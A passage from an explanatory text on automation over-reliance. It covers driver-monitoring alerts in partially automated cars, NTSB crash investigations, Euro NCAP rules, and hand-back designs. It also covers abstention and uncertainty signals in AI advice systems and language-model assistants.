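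## Attention alerts in partially automated cars

Carmakers already sell driver assistance as a convenience, but they also have to stop buyers from relying on it too much.

In a partially automated car, software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road, notice hazards the car misses and take over when the automation fails. This is Level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, a standards body. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise all work this way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by the insurance industry, says in *Partial automation safeguards* that there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. It can also create new risks by making it easier for the driver's attention to wander.

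Drivers visibly over-trust partial automation when they stop watching the road. Carmakers therefore install driver monitoring systems, which use the driver's hands, head or eyes to estimate whether the driver is paying attention to the road. The choice of mode reveals little, because a driver may properly leave partial automation on for hours, whereas people in the drone experiments showed over-trust by pressing "Auto" when they should have pressed "Manual".

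### Sensors, timers and escalating alerts

The older kind of monitoring uses a torque sensor that registers when the driver turns the steering wheel slightly, though some cars use a touch sensor instead. The newer kind uses a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on two crashes, describes how Ford's BlueCruise monitors the driver's attention in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. A camera on the steering column estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or a side window. Only looking at the windshield counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the software classes them as distracted and starts a series of alerts.

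*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes a different sequence in Tesla's 2020 Model 3, which measured attention only by steering torque at the time of the study.

| Stage | Ford BlueCruise, hands-free mode | Tesla Autopilot, 2020 Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Eyes off the road for 5 seconds | Too little turning force on the wheel |
| First alert | A message, plus a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument display | Icon, text and flashing blue light |
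| If the driver does not respond | Message and chime | Red icon, faster flashing and one tone, then two tones |
| Later alerts | Continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel | Continuous tone |
| Last resort | The car slows to about 6 mph, or stops if it cannot see the lane lines | The car slows, and Autopilot's steering stays unavailable for the rest of the drive |

The Tesla sequence ends with a lockout, which prevents the driver from switching the system back on for a set time or until the next trip. Mueller and colleagues explain that designers often begin with a mild alert to limit annoyance and avoid startling a driver into swerving. A visual alert fails if the driver is not looking at the display, so later stages add sound or touch. Slowing the car reduces the severity of any collision and gives a driver who is ignoring the alerts a reason to take over.

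The timers set how long a driver can be inattentive before the system responds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. BlueCruise's hands-required mode first warns the driver about the steering wheel only after 15 seconds without steering input, although the camera also monitors the driver's gaze.

### A fixed duty to watch

The trust calibration loop compares a person's reliance with the system's reliability in the current situation. Most attention alerts instead compare the driver's behaviour with a fixed rule. For example, the Mach-E's five-second limit is the same on an empty, straight highway and in a work zone.

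The car's abilities change much more than the alert rule does. When a Ford Mach-E is traveling above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that the system does not prevent crashes, but does not mention this limit. A driver who has often felt the car slow behind moving traffic could easily assume that it would also slow for a stopped car.

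BlueCruise matches some of the driver's duties to the conditions. Hands-free driving works only on highways that Ford has mapped for it, and only up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates beyond that, the car switches to hands-required mode. But that mode works up to 113 mph, a speed the NTSB considers far beyond the capabilities of automatic emergency braking.

There is a good argument for requiring the driver to watch at all times, because that duty still applies when the car does not detect that it is failing. A cue that depends on the car's estimate of its own reliability fails when the estimate is wrong, as it did for the drone with a dirty lens. The car did not request emergency braking in either of the Ford crashes, so a warning triggered by a detected hazard would probably not have sounded.

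A car can detect harder driving conditions without predicting a particular error. It measures its own speed, and its forward camera reads speed limit signs, including those in work zones. The car could allow the driver less time to look away at 75 mph than at 40. The NTSB notes that Ford did not design its system to lower its alert thresholds in harder conditions, such as those in the work zone where one of the crashes happened.

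### What inattention says about trust

A driver who looks away may trust the car too much, or may be bored or in the habit of checking a phone. Because people also look at phones in ordinary cars, inattention is better evidence of over-trust if it increases when the automation is on.

Several studies suggest that drivers are more distracted when using partial automation. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports a survey of 600 regular users of Autopilot, Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, who said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. In a month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drivers were much more likely to check their phones or do similar things while using it. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt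 limits set by partial automation systems*, some drivers multitasked more as the month went on, while others were more distracted with the system from the start. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that, throughout the month, one group was distracted more than 30% of the time when using the system.

Growing trust would explain why some drivers became less attentive with experience. After an earlier Volvo study, IIHS researcher Reagan said in the institute's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that the system may lull some drivers into a false sense of security. But Mueller and colleagues note that automation makes driving less stimulating and that people multitask to stay alert, so a driver who judges the car's abilities correctly can still get bored. The monitoring system records only behaviour, so it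 cannot distinguish over-trust from boredom.

### Fourteen drivers and 3,858 alerts

To learn how drivers respond to reminders over time, Mueller and colleagues analysed recordings from 14 people who had never used partial automation. After a 90-minute training session, each drove a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Cameras recorded the driver, the central screen and the road. Researchers coded where the drivers looked, what they did with their hands and whether they were doing something else.

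The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the alert sequences at the first, silent stage. The rates in the table are estimates that allow for differences between drivers.

| Week | First-stage alerts only | Per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts | Per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
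| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first week and the last, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers were learning how long they could ignore the wheel before the car made a sound. In the recordings around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Glances away from the road to places other than the display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving.

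Mueller and colleagues say that people learned to respond to alerts more quickly, but the evidence for this is mixed. First-stage alerts were about 0.4 seconds shorter from the second week onwards, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth. The larger change was that by the fourth week, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

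In 52% of the first-stage alerts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already touching the wheel when the alert began, as it was in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. These were not simply false alarms, because a resting hand gives little control of the car, but the torque sensor could not distinguish a resting hand from an absent one. It also could not identify what had moved the wheel. Drivers stopped 3% of the alerts with a knee or another body part, and 14% by turning a scroll button on the steering wheel.

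First-stage alerts drew drivers' eyes to the central screen, where the message appeared. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road, windows or mirrors before an alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The alerts lasted only about three seconds, but a reminder to pay attention should preferably not make drivers look away from the road.

Lockouts were rarer than reminders and less evenly spread among drivers. Four drivers had 16 lockouts in total, and one of them had 12. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after being locked out. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out deterred excessive misuse. Lockouts fell every week, but because one person had most of them, the decline mostly reflects how that person's behavior changed.

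The study had no group that drove without alerts, so it cannot separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of getting used to the car. The researchers coded only the periods around alerts, not whole trips. In about a third of the first-stage cases, they could not see where the driver was looking. Still, the decline in escalated alerts is hard to explain unless drivers had learned the sequence, because drivers who had just grown careless would have triggered more alerts of every kind.

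### Two crashes

The NTSB investigations show that a driver can keep within the timer and still crash. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision. The Mach-E's driver had been following navigation directions to a charging station.

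The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second in five. A glance of at least 0.2 seconds resets the alert timer, so he received no alert during those five seconds. The system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

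A driver who knew this rule could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2, spending about 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert. The San Antonio driver need not have known the rule, because the common habit of glancing back and forth between a screen and the road was enough to avoid an alert.

Over about ten minutes ending five and a half minutes before the crash, the car twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times the system detected his steering within two seconds. Eyes-off-road alerts followed at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. From these records, the NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The first of those long glances began at least 34 seconds before the crash, so the estimate covers a slightly longer period.

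Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit and killed their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had drunk alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened its effects. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

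Investigators seated another person in the same position in a Mach-E to test whether the camera could have missed a driver looking at a phone. When he looked straight at a phone resting on the wheel, the system consistently recorded his gaze as on the windshield. The camera sits behind the wheel and faces the driver, so it cannot detect an object that blocks the driver's view of the road. Ford did not design the system to detect drowsiness or impairment.

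The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. It had reached the same conclusion in its earlier investigations of partial automation, including one in Mountain View, California, where a Tesla driver had been playing a game on his phone. These investigations show how a monitoring system fails, which an average would not reveal, but they cannot show how many crashes the alerts prevent because they cover only crashes that happened.

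The agency recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. In a statement that the reporter David Shepardson quotes, Ford noted that one driver had drunk alcohol and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

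### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS began rating these safeguards in 2024 as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, and must use visual and audible warnings when the driver's attention leaves the road. Of the first 14 systems IIHS tested, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Driver monitoring is essential for partial automation safety* (2025).

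The systems had common weaknesses beyond their sensors. Mueller, who led the work, says in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that many systems' reminders came too late or were too weak to rouse a driver whose mind was wandering. Many systems also worked when occupants were unbelted or other safety features were switched off.

Ratings measure a system's design, and a better-rated system may not have fewer crashes. Experts also do not yet agree on what makes a design good. The NTSB found that IIHS and Consumer Reports, which both rate partial automation, sometimes assessed the same vehicle differently.

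### Tesla's recall

The largest attempt to strengthen attention alerts was Tesla's recall of cars with Autopilot. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was on. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that, according to the agency, Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and they could easily misuse it in situations it might not handle safely.

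After meetings with NHTSA that began in October 2023, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December covering every model with any version of Autopilot. In a later review of the recall, NHTSA quoted Tesla's description of the defect, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes that Tesla did not accept the agency's findings.

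Tesla sent out the remedy as a software update. Under its notice, quoted by Teslarati, Tesla could suspend drivers from Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, if they repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility". Unlike the lockout in the month-long study, which ended with the trip, the suspension was a penalty for repeated misuse.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether the remedy worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, asked about the remedy's effectiveness. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), at least 20 crashes had involved cars that already had the update. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's tests found no difference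 in how warnings began between cars with and without the update.

Twenty crashes in about five months do not show whether the update reduced misuse, because the count is not adjusted for miles driven with Autopilot. The camera result is more informative because any improvement in when the warnings began must have depended on the camera seeing the driver, so a driver who covered it would have lost that improvement.

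NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%. This figure counts cars that received the software and does not measure whether their drivers became more attentive. A car would count even if its driver never turned on an opt-in control.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. According to the NTSB's 2026 report, SAE showed little interest, while NHTSA continued its research and presented some results in November 2025. The board now recommends that NHTSA require every new car with partial automation to have monitoring that can reduce disengagement and misuse.

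The European Union regulates distraction more directly. According to the NTSB report, it has required advanced distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. These systems must follow the driver's gaze and warn of distraction whether the driver or the automation is steering. They do not measure trust, because a driver steering by hand has no automation to over-trust. UN Regulation 171 covers partial automation itself, under the name driver control assistance. In countries that apply it, a driver control assistance system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn a driver who is not.

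Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, sets stricter requirements than the law for carmakers that want its points. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), whose current version dates from July, defines two main kinds of distraction. A long distraction is a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. A short distraction is a series of glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. According to the NTSB, that count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds, ten times as long as the glance that reset Ford's timer.

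The second definition addresses the pattern in the San Antonio crash. Whether it would have produced an earlier warning depends on whether the driver looked at the road for two seconds between his longer glances away, which is unclear from the published record. A driver who learned the rule could still avoid both limits by repeatedly looking away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for two. That driver's eyes would be off the road 59% of the time, which is much better than 96%, and each two-second look would give the driver a real chance to see a stopped car.

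Euro NCAP also awards points for detecting phone use, including when the driver holds the phone at the top of the wheel or off-centre in front of the windshield. The windshield test excludes the centre of the driver's forward view, so a phone held there could still go undetected. Systems can also earn points for detecting impairment, microsleeps of one to two seconds, and drivers who become unresponsive.

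Under the protocol, a car with assisted driving can receive driver monitoring points only if its assistance system scores at least 50% for both monitoring and what Euro NCAP calls driving collaboration. The stated purpose of this condition is "to prevent overreliance".

### When drivers find the alerts annoying

Drivers who find the reminders tiresome may look for a way to stop them, and would then lose their protection. As with other alarms, unnecessary reminders make this more likely. Euro NCAP has several rules meant to keep drivers from switching monitoring off, and several others meant to give them less reason to do so.

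The monitoring must be on at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to turn it off with a single quick press of a button or adjust its sensitivity. A car earns no points for warning a driver who is glancing at a mirror or the instrument display, because these glances are part of driving. It earns points instead for making its collision and lane-keeping support more sensitive during those glances.

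Of the 15 points for distraction, 5.5 are for warnings and 9.5 are for changing the sensitivity of the support systems. If a car does both, the manufacturer may let it stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. The car then compensates when the driver looks away, instead of giving a warning every time. The weakness is that one acknowledgement early in a long drive could silence the warnings for hours, and the support systems would then have to catch what the driver misses, which they did not do in the two Ford crashes.

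A carmaker can also lose points for alerts that annoy drivers. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) provides for an on-road evaluation of every car and allows Euro NCAP to withhold or withdraw the score for a feature that causes serious driver acceptance problems. Euro NCAP's web page *On-road driving* lists user acceptance as a focus of its tests from 2026. Unlike a rating based only on how much a system detects, these rules give carmakers a reason to avoid both too few warnings and too many.

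Some evidence suggests drivers mind the alerts less than carmakers may fear. *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (IIHS, 2022) describes a survey of more than 1,000 US drivers on lane centring, automated lane changes and driver monitoring, in which respondents preferred partial automation with appropriate safeguards. People may answer differently after a week of reminders, but Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which many regular users found attention reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much more unpleasant.

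Drivers who stop using partial automation because the alerts irritate them lose a convenience but, on IIHS's reading of the evidence, no known safety benefit. If they instead keep the automation and defeat the monitoring, for instance by covering the camera, they still have the feature that makes it easier to look away but no longer get the reminders to look back. A designer who has to choose would do better to let annoyed drivers turn off the whole system than only the alerts.

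### Correcting trust or correcting behaviour

The evidence that alerts change behaviour is fairly good. Most drivers in the month-long study responded at the first stage, and escalated alerts became rarer. The evidence that alerts changed what drivers believed about the car is weaker. The Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel sooner after an alert, but they should have kept them on longer if the alerts had made them trust Autopilot less. The drivers did not rate their trust during the month, so this inference is based on their behaviour and is uncertain.

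The wording of the alerts may partly explain the result. The Tesla message told drivers to apply a slight turning force to the steering wheel but did not mention Autopilot's limitations. In the pothole experiment, the most effective cue told people that their choice might be a bad idea, and it appeared only when the drone had become unreliable. Car alerts appear when the driver's hands have been off the wheel or eyes off the road for too long, however well the car is driving, so drivers learn nothing from them about the car's reliability.

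Some drivers misunderstand even the lockout. In the 2022 survey, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not come back on. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that some of them confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. A driver who thinks the system is merely unavailable has no reason to connect this with having looked away.

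Alerts could even lead drivers to over-trust the car. A driver who gets a warning after every long glance at a phone may come to expect one before anything dangerous happens, although attention alerts respond to the driver's behavior and not to the road. None of these studies tested whether drivers make this mistake, but the San Antonio driver had received several alerts during his trip and still spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at a screen.

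For many purposes, it may be enough for alerts to change a driver's behaviour without changing their trust in the automation. A driver who watches the road only to avoid a lockout may still see a stopped car. But this works only to the extent that the sensors measure attention. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, and a person can face the road for a minute with their mind elsewhere. The easier it is to satisfy the sensors without paying attention, the more it matters what the driver believes about the automation.

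Mueller and colleagues suggest adapting the alerts to the person. A car could consider how often a driver has triggered alerts on a trip, how far the alerts escalated and what the driver did afterwards, then give earlier and stronger alerts to someone who keeps looking away. They also think earlier alerts and faster escalation for everyone might shorten the periods that drivers learn to exploit, though they have not tested this. An alert that also accounted for the car's limits would have to be specific, for example by warning the driver that the car will not slow down for a stopped vehicle at its current speed.

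## Handing the task back to the person

A warning leaves people free to carry on as before. In the pothole experiment, even the group that saw the most effective cue left 37% of its storm inspections to the drone. A hand-back removes that choice, because the system stops doing the task and the person has to act.

Handing the task back also breaks the cycle in which people keep doing the same thing and so never see evidence that would change their minds. An operator who has to inspect a road by hand learns how hard the task is, but learns about the drone only by comparing its verdict with their own. That comparison shows who was right only if the correct answer becomes known later.

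Designers can tie a hand-back to different triggers:

- A scheduled hand-back comes after a set time, whatever the person or the system is doing.
- A behaviour-triggered hand-back comes when the person seems inattentive or too reliant. The lockouts in some cars are a punitive version.
- A confidence-triggered hand-back comes when the system estimates that it is likely to fail, so it depends on error prediction.

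### Ten minutes of manual work

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the first two triggers in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants handled tracking and fuel management while automation handled an engine-status task, and they had to notice when the automation failed.

One group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people did so only if their monitoring up to that point had fallen below a set standard. Control groups used the automation throughout.

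All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, both groups that had been handed the task back caught significantly more, even though the automation was running again. Because monitoring was so poor at first, many people in the second group probably missed the standard, in which case the two groups received much the same treatment.

The experiment measured monitoring, not trust. The ten minutes of manual work may have made people doubt the automation, reminded them what an engine fault looks like, or relieved their boredom. They also increased people's workload, because people had to do all three tasks by hand during that time.

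### Returning the steering wheel

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) compared two ways of handing control back to drivers in a simulator. The simulator imitated Level 3 automation, which lets drivers turn to other things as long as they can take over with reasonable notice. On one 88-kilometre motorway drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. On both drives, it came back on after a minute, once the car was steady near the middle of its lane.

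The gaze trigger changed behaviour quickly. It could return control up to nine times in a drive, but only one driver reached nine. By the third time, about half had learned to keep the automation on by facing the road. Drivers in the Tesla study learned a timer's limits in much the same way.

Drivers took much longer to regain control than to change where they looked. After both kinds of hand-back, they made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a burst of them, and needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. The automation was set to 70 mph, and at that speed a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

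Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. Drivers' gaze wandered for up to 40 seconds after the gaze-triggered returns but was fairly steady after the scheduled ones. The steering results are less clear. The car's position in the lane varied by 0.27 metres after scheduled returns and 0.51 metres after gaze-triggered ones, but the difference was not significant, and the second figure has such a large spread that a few drivers may account for it. Drivers made more small steering corrections after scheduled returns. The researchers took this as a sign of better control, although such corrections usually increase when driving becomes more demanding.

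The comparison also doesn't separate whether drivers expected the handover from whether they were ready for it. The gaze trigger always returned control to drivers who were looking elsewhere, while the schedule returned it whether or not they were attentive. Where drivers were looking seems the likelier explanation for the result, because the main analysis covers only the first return in each drive, before they could have learned the six-minute schedule from experience. The sample size is unclear, since the article reports 46 participants, missing data for 12 and results for 37.

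Merat and colleagues consider it impractical to keep drivers involved by regularly returning control to them, and do not recommend it. A car that required a minute of steering every six minutes would lose much of the benefit its owner had paid for.

### Meeting failures in training

When automation fails, the task falls to the person without notice. Training can stage that moment where nothing depends on it.

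In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students oversee a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

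| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The verbal warning had little effect on its own. After one real failure, the group that had only been warned nearly matched the others, which is why it is better for people to experience failures in training than in real use. The experiment had only 23 usable participants, so each percentage is based on about ten people.

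The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. About 74% of the students accepted the false diagnosis, at similar rates in both groups. An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, tested the reverse. Trainees who had encountered false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. The lesson from a hand-back may be just as specific, so a driver who takes over at a confusing lane marking may learn nothing about how the car handles stopped vehicles.

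In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger version with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced it. In the two groups that worked longest with the aid, trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly and incompletely, as described earlier.

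Five of the 11 people who accepted the final false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following a faulty aid. But the results with early failures suggest that experience can make the error less common. Both experiments tested people on the same day as the failures, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

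### When the system withholds its answer

An advice system hands a case back to the person by giving no answer, which researchers call abstention, deferral or selective prediction. Simulations of this design usually assume that people then decide as they would have without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Their patients had acute respiratory failure, which may come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. The program showed every score to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it hid the scores most likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

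When the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time if they saw its scores, compared with 62% if they worked alone. Hiding the scores recovered part of that loss. But clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat significantly more conditions that needed treatment than clinicians working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Some may have taken a missing score for a low one, although everyone in this group had confirmed that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient does not have.

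The test favored deferral because the researchers used the confirmed diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. The program hid every wrong score, and only 11% of the hidden scores were right. A system that had to rely on its own confidence would hide more right scores and show some wrong ones.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classified images more accurately when they were told only that the model had deferred (61.9%) than when they were told nothing about the model (58.4%). The article suggests that they took the deferral message as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. In both studies, people probably drew conclusions from the absence of an answer, so designers have to find out how people interpret a deferral message.

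### Reliance after an abstention

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people are more willing to take an AI's advice when it sometimes abstains. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. They never learned which answers were right.

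One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available." on two of decisions three through six. The instructions told this second group that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

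| Self-rated financial skill | Always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The gap between the two kinds of user was significant, but the drop among less confident people was not significant on its own. People's belief in their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

Abstention seems to have kept confident users from disregarding advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, 57% of the always-advised group and 61% of the abstaining group accepted advice before abstentions began. Afterwards, 41% and 67% did. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view, because confident users in the abstaining group reported less mental strain. But they estimate that lower strain accounts for only about 2.3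 percentage points of the 15-point difference, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

Accepting a recommendation was never a mistake in the experiment, because each one was one of two good options, so higher acceptance does not show better calibration. Confident users in the abstaining group gave more accurate final answers than the others, but the experiment could not show whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. Because the abstentions were random, users could not learn from them where the AI was weak, as they could from a system that abstained on its doubtful cases.

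### A person who is not ready

When a person's behaviour triggers the hand-back, control goes to the people least prepared to take over. The thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* notes that automation slows drivers' reactions and that the return of control causes a sudden spike in workload. Even when the return was planned, the 26 drivers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* took significantly longer to take back control after reading a newspaper than after monitoring the system.

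The inequality rule from the drone experiments treats P_man, the person's chance of success, as fixed, but after a hand-back it starts low and rises. Suppose an autopilot keeps to its course 70% of the time, while a pilot who takes over manages 50% for the first 40 seconds and 80% from then on. Over one minute, the pilot averages 60%, worse than the autopilot. Over two minutes their averages are equal, and over five minutes the pilot averages 76%. On these figures, a one-minute hand-back, as in Merat and colleagues' simulator, would consist mostly of the pilot's worst performance.

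### Too many hand-backs and too few

Unnecessary hand-backs can lead people to stop using a good system. *Humans and Automation*, the 1997 article that defined misuse and disuse, identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse and says they often occur because designers ignore how rare the problem is. In the earlier example of a system that is right 95% of the time, about three-quarters of the flagged outputs were correct. If the system handed those cases back and later revealed its answers, users would find that it had usually been right and that most of their work had been unnecessary.

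When a system hands a task back, it is better for the person to answer first and then see the system's answer, provided that someone eventually finds out which was correct. Hiding the system's answer altogether would conceal its mistakes, but it would also deprive users of the evidence they need to judge the system.

When hand-backs are rare, the person gets little practice for them. A system that is confident about 99 tasks in 100 hands back only one, and it is probably a hard one. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated of the aids they compared. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several studies for the claim that shifting work between person and machine preserves skills and brings other benefits. One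 of them, the engine experiment, measured monitoring, so it provides little evidence about manual skill.

Scheduled hand-backs can give the person practice on routine cases, but they reduce accuracy on those cases if the system is better at them. Suppose a system is right on 98% of routine cases and a person is right on 90%. Returning five routine cases in every hundred loses 0.4 correct answers on average. If the practice keeps the person at 60% instead of 40% on two hard cases that the system cannot do, it gains 0.4 correct answers, which exactly offsets the loss. The practice is worth more than this if the hard cases are the dangerous ones.

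### When a warning is safer

Handing the task back is the better choice only if the person, in their present state and in the time available, would do it better than the system. A doctor reading scans can usually take a few more minutes over a case that the AI declines. A driver looking at a phone doesn't have that time, so a car that can still steer should warn first and keep control while the driver looks up. A warning is also safer than a hand-back when the person is overloaded with other work or cannot do the task at all, like a patient consulting an AI doctor.

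False triggers are another reason to prefer a warning, but only if people can tell which triggers are false. In the earlier drone example, acting on a justified trigger gained 30 percentage points and acting on a false one lost 10. If 40% of triggers are justified, handing back every time gains an average of 6 points per trigger. If the system only warns, and the operator obeys 80% of the justified warnings and 20% of the false ones, the average gain is 8.4 points. An operator who obeys 60% of both gains only 3.6 points and would do better with the hand-back.

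## Uncertainty highlighting and verification prompts in language model assistants

An assistant that is unsure about part of its answer can still give the answer but colour the uncertain words, say that it is unsure, or ask the user to check before accepting. Users can then decide how far to rely on the answer.

A language model's answers are harder to mark for uncertainty than the drone's verdicts because one answer can contain a dozen claims, some true and some false, while the drone gave a single verdict per image. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that an answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that uncertainty is harder to measure reliably for language models than for older systems that only predict a label.

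### Where the signal comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways to measure a language model's uncertainty:

- **Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each one is to come next. A low probability means that the model could easily have written something else.
- **Stated confidence.** The developer asks the model to report a score or a phrase along with its answer.
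- **Agreement between samples.** The system asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers match, as the LLaMA assistant did in the trust-matched experiments.

A fourth option is a separate checker, a program trained to find errors in the model's output.

Token probability costs almost nothing, because the model calculates it anyway. To get a score for a word made of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities and then calculated

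uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

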